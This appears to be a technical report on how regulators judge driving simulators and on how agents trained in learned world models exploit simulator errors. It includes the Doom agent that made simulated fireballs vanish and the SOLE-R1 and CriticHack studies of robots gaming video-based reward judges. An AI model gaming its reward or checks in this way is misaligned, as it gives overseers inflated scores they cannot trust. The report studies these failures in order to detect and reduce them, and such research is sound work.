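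Global Technical Regulation 26 serves both systems. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in an online archive of vehicle rules. It changes no national law by itself, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but the United Nations' formal notice for Regulation 185 (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them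 do.

The rules have several parts that depend on one another:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer needs audited procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service.
- **Safety case.** It has to make a structured argument, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions for which it was designed.
- **Three kinds of test.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
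- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer has to watch how the vehicles perform after release, report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and use what it learns.
- **Data recorder.** Each vehicle stores data that investigators can read after an accident.

The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't quantify this standard. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Simulation results therefore support the company's argument for approval. If the shuttle company claims that its vehicle stops for children who run out from behind vans, and most of the evidence is simulated, the authority has to decide whether the simulator is credible enough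 to support that claim. Sidley notes that authorities would assess whether test environments are suitable, and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

### What a manufacturer has to show about its simulator

The EU had similar requirements four years earlier. Regulation 2022/1426 of the European Commission includes criteria for judging validation results from "virtual toolchains", meaning the simulator together with the software around it. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, calls it Europe's first framework for approving automated driving systems. The criteria are in Part 4 of the regulation's third annex, as issued in 2022, and cover the following:

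- **Versions.** The manufacturer keeps every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for the approval, and can trace each result to the version that generated it.
- **People.** It documents the experience of those who built the simulator and those who run it.
- **Data.** It records the origin and quality of the data used to build and validate the models.
- **Purpose and limits.** It describes what the simulator is for, its assumptions and known limitations, and how badly an error in it could affect safety.
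- **Verification.** It checks the code, estimates numerical errors, and finds out which inputs the results are sensitive to.
- **Validation.** It chooses measures of agreement with real tests, justifies the accuracy it requires, and reports the results for the parts of the toolchain and for the whole.
- **Uncertainty.** It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the models and the results, so that it can allow a safety margin.

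Much of this resembles NASA's list of factors, including the grading of evidence by risk. The JRC, the Commission's science service, has published technical guidance on applying the criteria.

The UN rules cover much of the same ground, as objections to the draft show. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, told the US road-safety regulator that the section on simulation credibility was "extremely prescriptive". It objected especially to documenting the qualifications of individual staff, and complained that the rules gave no clear benchmark for how much validation is sufficient. Both complaints can hold because the draft specified the paperwork in detail but not the acceptable error. A developer could complete all the documentation without knowing whether an error of 0.9 metres in a stopping distance would be acceptable.

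Carmakers also asked WP.29's working group to clarify how long they must keep the data used to validate a simulator. In May 2026, experts found that the group had left the agreed clarification out of the final draft, and they restored it before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without the validation data, nobody can check after an accident whether the simulator ever represented the circumstances correctly.

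Official guidance, now in draft, should settle some of these doubts. The draft explains each requirement with examples and covers frameworks for simulation credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

The main differences from aviation are in who sets the tolerances and what the simulator is used for:

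| | Flight simulators under Part 60 | Driving simulators under the EU and UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated use | Training and checking pilots | Producing evidence about the driving system |
| Referent | Mostly the aircraft maker's flight tests | Track and road tests, largely chosen by the manufacturer |
| Tolerances | The FAA sets them for each test | The manufacturer proposes and justifies them |
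| Repeat checks | All objective tests every year | The manufacturer manages and documents each version |
| Assessor | The FAA, which also runs tests | An approval authority where one exists, mainly through documents and audits |

Fixed tolerances suit aircraft because every A300 simulator represents the same machine, which the manufacturer has measured. A driving simulator also represents streets and people, which differ from town to town. A regulator could still fix tolerances for the vehicle itself, such as its stopping distance or turning circle, because these measurements are as repeatable as an aircraft's, but neither the EU nor the UN has done so.

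Leaving so much to the manufacturer is a weakness because the manufacturer also writes the account of its own simulator. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to credibility, including the EU's, and finds that they rely on self-reported information, with few ways to check it independently. The paper describes this as a serious problem when an outside supplier provides the models, as the shuttle company's supplier did. It also finds the EU text general and qualitative. The criticism of self-reporting applies less to an authority that uses its power to run its own tests, but the UN rules let each country decide whether to do so.

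### Simulators that are learned, and simulators used only for training

The EU's 2022 criteria include no separate provisions for simulators learned from data. The accounts of the UN rules by UN News, the US regulator and Sidley don't mention any either, and Sidley notes that the draft did not mandate any specific technology. A company that uses a generative video model for testing therefore has to meet the same kinds of criteria as it would with a conventional simulator. Some are easy to meet. For example, the company can store the weights from each round of retraining and label every result with the version that produced it. Checking numerical error, or validating the tyre model separately from the camera model, is much harder when the simulator is a single network.

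Industry standards have the same difficulty. In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard that Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes as a common way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy. ISO's scope statement for the final draft of a standard on virtual test environments covers open-loop and closed-loop testing but excludes validating individual simulation models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. This exclusion makes sense when an environment contains separate models that someone else can validate. But a video network that generates the whole street is both the environment and the model, so excluding the model would leave an assessor with little to assess.

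WP.29's current work on artificial intelligence mostly concerns AI that drives the car. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. According to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how these networks make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the causes of accidents. All three concerns apply equally to a learned simulator. A separate group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles for June 2027.

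Judging by the official descriptions, the credibility criteria do not cover simulators that a company uses only for training. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the draft's criteria as covering the environment used "to qualify the safe operation" of the driving system. The title of the EU's criteria limits them to toolchains used in validation, and a related UN rule on driver assistance from UNECE, WP.29's parent body, uses almost the same title. If the shuttle company trained its policy in a learned simulator and then gathered all its evidence on tracks and roads, it would not have to show that the simulator was credible. An auditor of its safety management system could still ask about the simulator, because that system covers development. But the auditor would be examining the company's procedures, without a list of what a training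 simulator must get right.

An airline gets credit for simulator hours that replace hours in an aircraft, so the FAA has to know how well the simulator substitutes for the aircraft. By contrast, no regulator requires driving software to have a certain number of hours of training. A carmaker gets credit only for test results, so regulators examine the simulators that produce them.

### Regulating the finished system

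There is a good case for regulating a vehicle's behaviour and not the simulator used to train it. People are injured by what the vehicle does, and the simulator matters to them only through that behaviour. Similarly, a driving examiner tests a learner without inspecting the car park where they practised. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes a general version of this argument in a letter about test simulators and paperwork, which objects to rules about manufacturers' internal processes. It says such rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of the people who apply them. It also doubts that any government has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the rules would require, and warns that heavy documentation can slow improvements to the software. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to training. AAMVA, the association that represents US motor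 vehicle administrators, also favours rules about what the system must accomplish over rules about its design.

A further reason is that an accurate simulator is not always the best one for training. Requiring every training simulator to match reality would penalise useful distortions, such as comma.ai's practice of bringing its simulated drives back towards the human driver's route.

For regulators to rely on performance alone, as this case requires, they need tests of the finished system that would expose whatever the training got wrong. The Alliance's own letter gives reasons to doubt that such tests exist yet. In it, the Alliance argues that nobody can currently measure whether software drives as well as a competent and careful human, and quotes the US regulator's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards are not available.

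Eriksson sees a related problem in the EU regulation, which tests a system's overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its components. He argues that because testing continues on the road after release, the public is exposed to uncertainties the approval process left unresolved, and so becomes the subject of an experiment. His criticism applies to the whole approach, not to simulators in particular, but a fault that a developer could have found in the training simulator may still first appear on the road.

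### Examining the training environment too

Flight 587 is the best argument for looking at training as well. The first officer had passed his required checks, but these routine checks covered a standard set of situations and did not stop a habit that was dangerous mainly in a wake at high speed. Driving software can also learn habits that its examiners don't test. Because the same software runs in every vehicle of a fleet, one bad habit can appear in thousands of places on the same day.

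In July 2026, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposed making the simulated environment a separate subject of oversight, alongside the content that AI systems generate and the actions they take. It builds on a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which describes a faulty world model as "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong". The paper argues that a flaw in one learned environment can reach every system trained in it, every certificate that relies on it and every decision it informs, and may go undetected at every stage. It concludes that whoever deploys such a system should establish that the environment is valid before anyone trusts the system.

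The proposal ties this duty to the intended use instead of the type of model, and the duty begins when a world model's predictions are used to control physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certificate on which others rely. A video model that generates scenery for a film would be exempt, but the same model would be covered if a company used it to train a driverless shuttle. The deployer would have to validate the environment for that use, test the trained system in the real world, and measure how safely the system behaves near the limits of what the environment represents well. The deployer would also have to keep time-stamped records that identify the simulator version and protect the simulator against tampering, because corrupting the training environment could let an attacker influence the policy without touching the vehicle.

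These are principles for design, contracts and audits, without legal force or numerical thresholds. Stanford Law School considers a rigid regime premature because the science of evaluating world models is incomplete. The emphasis on intended use partly answers the objection about useful distortions. For example, comma.ai could justify its bent drives as valid for teaching a policy to recover from a drift, but not for testing the policy. However, the proposal doesn't explain how to establish that a distortion is harmless for training, which is a separate question from the simulator's accuracy.

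Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the UN draft, was more concerned about who checks manufacturers' safety claims. The US consumer organisation wants an agency or independent experts to assess them, because otherwise a safety case may become an unreviewed statement by the company. A duty to validate training environments would also need independent review, because it would add little beyond another document if the developer alone decided that its environment was valid.

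A regulator could use information about a training simulator without having to approve the simulator itself. Suppose a shuttle company had to disclose that its training recordings contained almost no rain, and that it had never compared its simulated pedestrians with real ones. The regulator could then test the finished vehicle on wet roads and at busy crossings. It would still base its decision on how the vehicle behaves, and developers such as comma.ai could still distort their simulators deliberately. The regulator could also focus a small number of expensive tests on the conditions where training is most likely to have gone wrong. This approach would fail if the company didn't know its simulator's weaknesses, or if the relevant situations were too dangerous or rare to stage.

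The UN rules already let authorities ask for such a disclosure in the safety case or the audit of the management system. A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would go further by adding a management system for AI that covers data, model development, validation and changes. Authorities would audit this system instead of testing each model or reapproving every update. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the papers for WP.29's continuing work. The group revising the driving rules holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with end-to-end AI among the proposed topics. Its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

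## How training an agent exploits errors in its simulator

Training an agent requires more of a simulator than prediction does, though regulators mostly leave the simulators used for training to the companies that use them. When engineers score a simulator's predictions against a recording, the recording fixes the inputs, whereas in training the policy's own actions determine them. The training algorithm keeps whatever changes to the policy raise the simulated score. A change can raise the score by improving the policy or by leading it into states where the simulator errs in its favour, and engineers cannot tell which from the score alone.

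### Picking the best of several estimates

Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to choose among ten braking routines for the driverless shuttle. All ten actually stop the shuttle from 50 km/h in 16.0 metres. The simulator's error for each routine is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the engineer picked a routine at random, its predicted stopping distance would average 16.0 metres. But the engineer picks the routine with the shortest predicted distance, and that prediction averages 15.2 metres. With 1,000 routines to choose from, it averages 14.4 metres, because the engineer is selecting the routine whose stopping distance the simulator underestimates the most.

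Uneven errors make this worse, because choosing by predicted score favours the routines that the simulator predicts least reliably. If the recordings contain few examples of one routine, its error might have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The engineer then picks that routine about 36% of the time, although it is only one of ten, and when the engineer picks it, its predicted stop is about 2 metres too short.

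A training algorithm compares far more than ten options, though they are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) traces the problem to how simulators are trained. Developers usually minimise the average prediction error, but a policy's real performance depends on the errors along the path it takes. In the paper's example, a simulator is 99% accurate on average but gets one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly.

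### How errors compound

An error early in a rollout can make later inputs less like the training data, so later predictions are likely to be worse. This happens even when no policy is being trained in the simulator. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then replayed the same actions 1,000 times through a learned model. The predictions spread further apart as the rollout went on, and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared.

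Suppose each step of a rollout has a 1% chance of departing from what the real system would do. About 90% of rollouts would still be right after 10 steps, but only about 37% after 100, the rollout length used to train the Robotic World Model's policies.

### The simulation lemma

A theorem called the simulation lemma limits how much such errors can change a policy's score. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A policy's value is its expected total of discounted rewards, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest one-step error in total variation, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event at the next step. If the simulator gets the rewards right, then

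|simulated value − real value| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the error is 99, while the highest possible value is 100. The lemma therefore guarantees almost nothing, since a policy that scores 99 in simulation could score 0 in reality.

The 99 comes from adding up worst cases. Misplacing 1% of the probability at one step can cost at most 1% of the 99 points still to come, or 0.99 points, and the lemma charges that loss for the equivalent of 100 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts the same probability several times. A rollout that has already gone completely wrong can't go wrong again. Counting each departure once gives a limit of

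1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is about 50 for the same numbers. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller limit is possible without further assumptions. Their proof uses two imaginary worlds. In one, the agent stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of dropping into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. The values are 100 and about 50. A simulator that leaves out a robot's falls would make this kind of error.

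Even the tighter limit assumes that the error is at its maximum in every state, that it always pushes the value the same way, and that the policy never recovers. Most errors are milder. For example, if a simulator places the shuttle 10 centimetres too far left, the policy steers back. But these assumptions are more plausible for a policy trained in the simulator, because training rewards it for finding large, lasting errors in its favour. The guarantee for such a policy is also weaker, as Lobel and Parr note, because it can fall short of the best possible policy by up to twice the limit, or 99.5 points out of 100 in this example.

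Engineers also can't easily measure ε. If the simulator always puts the shuttle at 15.0 metres and it is always at 15.1, the total variation is 1, the maximum, because the simulated and real positions never match. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, consider a distance that would count this error as 10 centimetres, but using it requires assuming a limit on how sharply the policy's value changes from one state to another. They say this assumption generally can't be verified in their setting.

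### An agent that cheated its simulator

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from the experiments with the video game Doom in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a network on them to predict what happens next, and trained the agent entirely within those predictions.

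Early agents found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. The agent also had access to the network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal states of the game engine.

They made the simulator's errors harder to exploit by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the network's predictions are. They trained an agent at each temperature and ran it 100 times in the actual game.

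| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the actual game. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator's predictions are almost deterministic and the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the agent faces no hazard and learns nothing useful. At 1.15, the simulated fireballs are less predictable than the real ones, and an agent that learns to survive them scores higher in the actual game than in training. At 1.30, the simulated game is too hard, and the agent's score in the actual game falls.

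Anyone who chose among the five agents by simulated score would have picked the one with the lowest actual score. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature by testing every agent in the actual game because a failed run in Doom harms no one. A shuttle company that tuned its simulator this way would have to run policies as bad as the first two on real shuttles.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including agents that gamed the signal used to train them. The accounts show that experienced researchers fail to foresee such gaming, though anecdotes can't show how often it happens.

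### Short rollouts

Researchers had developed most of the main countermeasures by 2020. The experiments described here used simulated robots, with the physics program MuJoCo in place of the real world.

Janner and colleagues' method, MBPO, limits how far errors can compound by starting each rollout from a state that the agent has actually visited and running the learned model for only a few steps. On the hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged task, MBPO needed 300,000 steps of experience to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

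They also checked for exploitation by comparing the policy's simulated and actual scores. The two were highly correlated on the hopping task, and the model tended to underestimate the policy's actual score across all the tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the method, often with 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one, and uses the real steps to limit the effect of the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed simulation length with an estimate of where the model is reliable enough to continue.

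A short rollout can't show consequences that take longer to appear, so the algorithm has to estimate later rewards with another learned function, which may also be wrong. Short rollouts are also of little use in testing, because an engineer who wants to know whether the shuttle completes its route has to simulate the whole route.

### Penalties for uncertainty

When a team can't collect more data, it can penalise the policy for going where the model is unreliable. MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, subtracts an uncertainty estimate u from the reward at each step:

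penalised reward = reward − λ·u

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a manoeuvre with a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6, while a familiar one with a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 7. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised score never exceeds the policy's real score. This guarantee would be valuable safety evidence, but they had no such u, so their experiments used a heuristic based on the variance that the networks predict.

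*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard limit on disagreement among four trained networks. If the predictions of any two differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to a state called HALT, which carries a large negative reward and has no exit. Learning was stable with this limit, and the simulated score never substantially exceeded the actual one. When the limit was removed, policies on three of the four tasks could deteriorate after a few hundred updates, a sign that they were exploiting the simulator's errors.

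Both penalties fail where the networks share an error. The five shuttle networks were trained only on dry roads, so the penalty on a wet road would have been close to zero. Penalties also keep the policy close to the recorded data, so its performance depends on what was recorded. On a four-legged task, MOReL scored 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with recordings of random movement. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOPO gets its best results with short rollouts, so the penalty doesn't remove the need for them. It also reports that finding MOReL's threshold requires comparing the networks on every recorded state and action.

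### Training the network on its own rollouts

A network trained only on clean recordings never receives its own mistakes as input. Li and colleagues addressed this in the Robotic World Model by training the network on its own rollouts, an idea Janner and colleagues trace to work by Erik Talvitie in 2014. Video models use related techniques. *WMPO* (2025) trains its network on noisy frames to reduce distortion in long videos, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes networks that receive past frames as well as the current one.

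These techniques reduce compounding errors, but the actions still come from recordings, so the network isn't trained on the actions a new policy will take. The techniques can also teach the network to make false predictions. For example, if the simulated gripper drifts and misses a cup that the real gripper lifted, the recording still shows the cup in the air, so training pushes the network to raise a cup that the gripper isn't holding.

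### Randomising the simulator

In *domain randomization*, a long-standing technique for conventional simulators, engineers change the simulator's settings from run to run so that a policy can't rely on any one version of it. For the braking program, they might pick a friction coefficient between 0.45 and 0.80 at random for each run. A policy that has to stop before a crossing in every run learns to leave nearly 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h, although a dry road needs only 15.

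This robustness makes the policy more cautious, and too much variation can make the task impossible to learn. Randomization also protects only against the variations that developers include. If every version of the simulator omits spray from passing lorries, the policy never practises driving through it. A video network has no friction setting to vary, so developers have to vary the images, the sampling temperature or the network itself. MBPO varies the network by picking a member of its ensemble at random for each prediction.

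### Fresh data from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to run the new policy on the real machine, record where the simulator was wrong, and retrain the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed such a loop for harder tasks, and Amigo and colleagues used one with the G1 humanoid robot. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that real trials should always improve the world model as well as the policy, as they do in the 1991 algorithm Dyna.

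To find the simulator's errors, Dann and colleagues train an adversarial policy that is rewarded for reaching states where the one-step error is large, and they collect real data there. In a controlled two-dimensional test, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible real performance.

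Fresh data can correct even the errors that all the copies of a network share. But collecting it means running on real hardware a policy that may have learned to exploit the simulator. This is acceptable for a robot arm behind a protective screen but not for a shuttle among pedestrians. The adversary would steer the shuttle towards the situations that its simulator predicts worst. Each round of data collection and retraining also produces a new policy, which may exploit a new error.

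### Robot policies trained inside video models

Hou and colleagues describe how robotics researchers first used world models to check or rank candidate actions, then began training whole policies inside them. These policies are often large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. WMPO trains such a policy entirely on video generated by a world model. It first fine-tunes the world model on a small set of the policy's own real attempts, so that the model also learns what the policy's failures look like.

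Real-robot trials show that a better simulator can produce a much better policy. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compares policies trained in a world model before and after a repair. The repair used simulated examples of how different actions from the same starting point change the outcome. Each policy made 50 attempts in each of four scenes. Both faced the same object placements, in random order, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Overall success rose from 46.0% to 76.5%, and success on a two-step task with a cup and a banana rose from 14% to 62%.

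The trials measure how much the simulator's faults reduce performance, but a success rate alone can't show whether a policy failed because it exploited a fault or because it learned too little. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare what the simulator rewarded with what really happened. After each round of reinforcement learning, *GroundedDream* (2026) replays the policy's actions in a separate simulator and checks whether the rewards agree. In its 600 real-robot runs across four tasks, the most successful policy on every task came from the world model that had an extra step to align its physical behaviour. The replay can reveal exploitation as it develops, although the separate simulator may have faults of its own.

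When a simulator generates video, a second network often judges from the video whether the robot succeeded, and the agent can exploit that network's errors too. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tests such judges in reinforcement learning on robots and counts a failed attempt as reward hacking if the judge scored it as a success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were the judges, most failures were of this kind. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit when a gripper was only close to its target.

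*CriticHack* (2026) measured the effect on a real robot in a task with a drawer. Before reinforcement learning, the policies succeeded in 10.8% of 120 trials and handled the wrong object in 8.3%. After training on a learned visual reward called Robometer, they succeeded in 17.5% but handled the wrong object in 24.2%. The success rate alone would have shown only an improvement. Policies trained on a completion-based reward instead succeeded in 20.0% of trials and handled the wrong object in 10.0%, so improving the success rate did not require so many extra errors.

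### Validating again after training

Training a policy in a carefully validated simulator can take the simulator outside its domain of validation, even if nobody changes the simulator. Suppose a shuttle simulator's stopping distances are off by 0.2 metres in ordinary stops but are 3 metres too short when the shuttle brakes hard while turning. If 1% of the recorded stops involve braking hard while turning, the average error in validation is 0.23 metres. A policy trained to save time may learn to brake late and hard while turning, because this works well in the simulator. If it does so in 40% of its stops, the average error for that policy is 1.3 metres.

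Janner and colleagues measured this effect by training a model on data from one policy, improving the policy further, and testing the model on each new version without retraining it. The model's error grew as the policy became less like the one that had collected the data. More training data slowed this growth but did not stop it.

An exact formula in MOPO shows which errors matter:

simulated score − real score = γ × total over the simulated visits of (real value of the predicted next state − real value of the actual next state)

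The total is an expected value, with later visits discounted. An error contributes only if the policy visits the state where it occurs in the simulator and the error changes how well the policy will do afterwards. A wrongly coloured shop front contributes nothing unless the policy reacts to it. Accuracy on the original recordings affects the total only where the recordings overlap with the states the policy visits.

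Engineers therefore need to repeat the validation on the states that the trained policy visits. They can log its simulated drives, pick out the manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings, and reproduce them on a test track. Some simulated states have no real counterpart, such as a box halfway through teleporting into a robot's hand, but the formula also works if the simulator and reality swap roles. Engineers can then run the policy on the real machine, start the simulator from each state the machine reaches, and compare the simulator's predictions with what the machine does next.

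The results apply only to that policy. If the company uses them to retrain the simulator and then retrains the policy, the new policy may visit different states, so the company has to repeat the comparison. Eventually it has to stop training and validate the simulator for the policy it intends to release.

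## Which checks predict how well trained policies work

Validating a simulator again for every new policy is too slow for a team that retrains its simulator every week, so the team needs a quick way to tell whether a simulator is worth training a policy in. The usual measure is one-step prediction error, which takes seconds to compute but is a poor guide. Error over a longer rollout is better for ruling simulators out. The most promising check so far is to run in the simulator a policy whose real-world behaviour is already known, though few studies have tested this.

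### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train a simulator to assign high probability to the recorded next states, then use it to find actions that earn a high reward. The training objective doesn't depend on the reward, so a simulator can improve on one objective while getting worse on the other.

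One study trained 1,000 networks to simulate a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 to simulate a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. It compared each network's likelihood (the probability it assigned to a set of transitions) with the reward of a controller that planned with that network. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on recordings of expert control, but there was no clear trend on data spread across the whole range of possible states.

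They then took a cart-pole network whose controller earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, looking for changes that would lower the reward but not the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Nobody deliberately degrades a simulator this way in practice, but the experiment shows that a bad simulator can have almost the same weights as a good one and a higher likelihood.

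Weighting training toward states near the best path helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that path in advance. Three years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of remedies, still described the best way to learn the model as unresolved.

### An exact rebuild of the Robotic World Model

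Singh's audit, completed in November 2026, covers the Robotic World Model for ANYmal D, from its data file to the policies trained in it. The model's developers had released their code, one trained network and a 200-second recording of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network and, before training anything, confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

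Singh found a fault in the released evaluation code by asking what the commands recorded at each robot reset could physically mean. The code gave the network each joint command one step late, which raised the measured one-step error by 55%.

### One step ahead and a hundred steps ahead

The Robotic World Model learns from its own eight-step rollouts. The older method, *teacher forcing*, gives the network the true previous state at every training step. Singh trained simulators both ways, holding out each of the ten recorded episodes once. In a separate test, Singh *pruned* trained simulators, setting the smallest 30% of their weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run them.

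| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, as a multiple of error with rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept after pruning 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

Skill here means how much better a simulator predicts than a forecast that nothing changes, so a negative figure means the pruned copy did worse than that forecast. Policy training uses 100 steps, and at that length teacher forcing doubles the error and pruning removes most of the skill. A team that checked only one step ahead would have wrongly chosen teacher forcing and accepted the pruned copy. A short period of further training restored the pruned copies.

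To find out why the order reverses, Singh started two copies of a simulator from almost identical states, gave them the same commands, and measured how the gap between them changed. The gap grew in simulators trained to predict one or two steps ahead and shrank in those trained on eight or more of their own steps. A one-step test can't reveal this difference because it always starts from a true state.

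Singh compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Across 97 simulators, the correlation with error at 100 steps was only 0.32 for one-step error but 0.84 for eight-step error. Measuring error at eight steps is therefore a reasonable way to predict long-range accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a policy will work.

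Singh also looked for a signal that could warn during a rollout that the predictions had become useless. A test of whether the predicted joint angles agreed with the predicted joint speeds did no better than chance. Resetting the simulator to the robot's true state on a fixed schedule gave lower error than resetting it whenever that test raised an alarm.

### Disagreement that ranks errors but misjudges their size

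A follow-up to the Robotic World Model has five output heads and subtracts their disagreement from the policy's reward. Singh compared this disagreement with the actual error, first in a preprint, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), and again in the audit. At 100 steps, the rank correlation was 0.90, so predictions with more disagreement tended to be worse. The correlation is high partly because both disagreement and error grow during a rollout, but it was still 0.42 among predictions from the same rollout and at similar depth.

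The disagreement was far too small to serve as an estimate of uncertainty. If an uncertainty estimate is well calibrated and the errors are normally distributed, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. For the released network at 100 steps, only 4.6% did. The disagreement would have to be 31 times larger to cover 68%. If the shuttle company's simulator had the same fault, a stated uncertainty of 10 centimetres should be about 3 metres.

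This is partly because the heads share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. The released code also feeds all five heads their average prediction at each step, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but their predictions were still far too confident.

Each head also predicts its own standard deviation σ, which is meant to represent scatter in the robot's motion. The training loss compares the true value y with a random sample from the head's prediction, whose mean is μ. On average this loss equals

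(μ − y)² + σ²

The network can always lower the second term by shrinking σ, no matter how noisy the robot is. In one-step predictions, the predicted σ was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The scatter part of the ensemble's total variance was therefore almost zero by construction.

The required correction grows from 6.6 at the first step to 31 at the hundredth, so a penalty strength λ that is right at the start of a rollout is nearly five times too weak by the end. Fitting a separate multiplier for each horizon to the measured errors brought one-sigma coverage to within ten percentage points of 68%, but very large errors remained more common than predicted.

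Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested whether such penalties still work once a policy exploits the simulator. They trained policies without any penalty, kept the five whose simulated scores most exceeded their actual ones, and replayed those policies' simulated steps in MuJoCo to measure the learned simulator's true errors. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, first on recordings made by other policies and then on the exploiting policies' own rollouts.

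| Penalty | Half-cheetah, recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The penalties became less informative on the half-cheetah in exactly the situation they are meant for, but they stayed informative on the one-legged hopper. Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties detected errors better than distance from the training data. This is useful in training, because a policy can safely move away from the training data wherever the simulator is still accurate. But it also means that low disagreement doesn't show that a policy has stayed inside the domain of validation.

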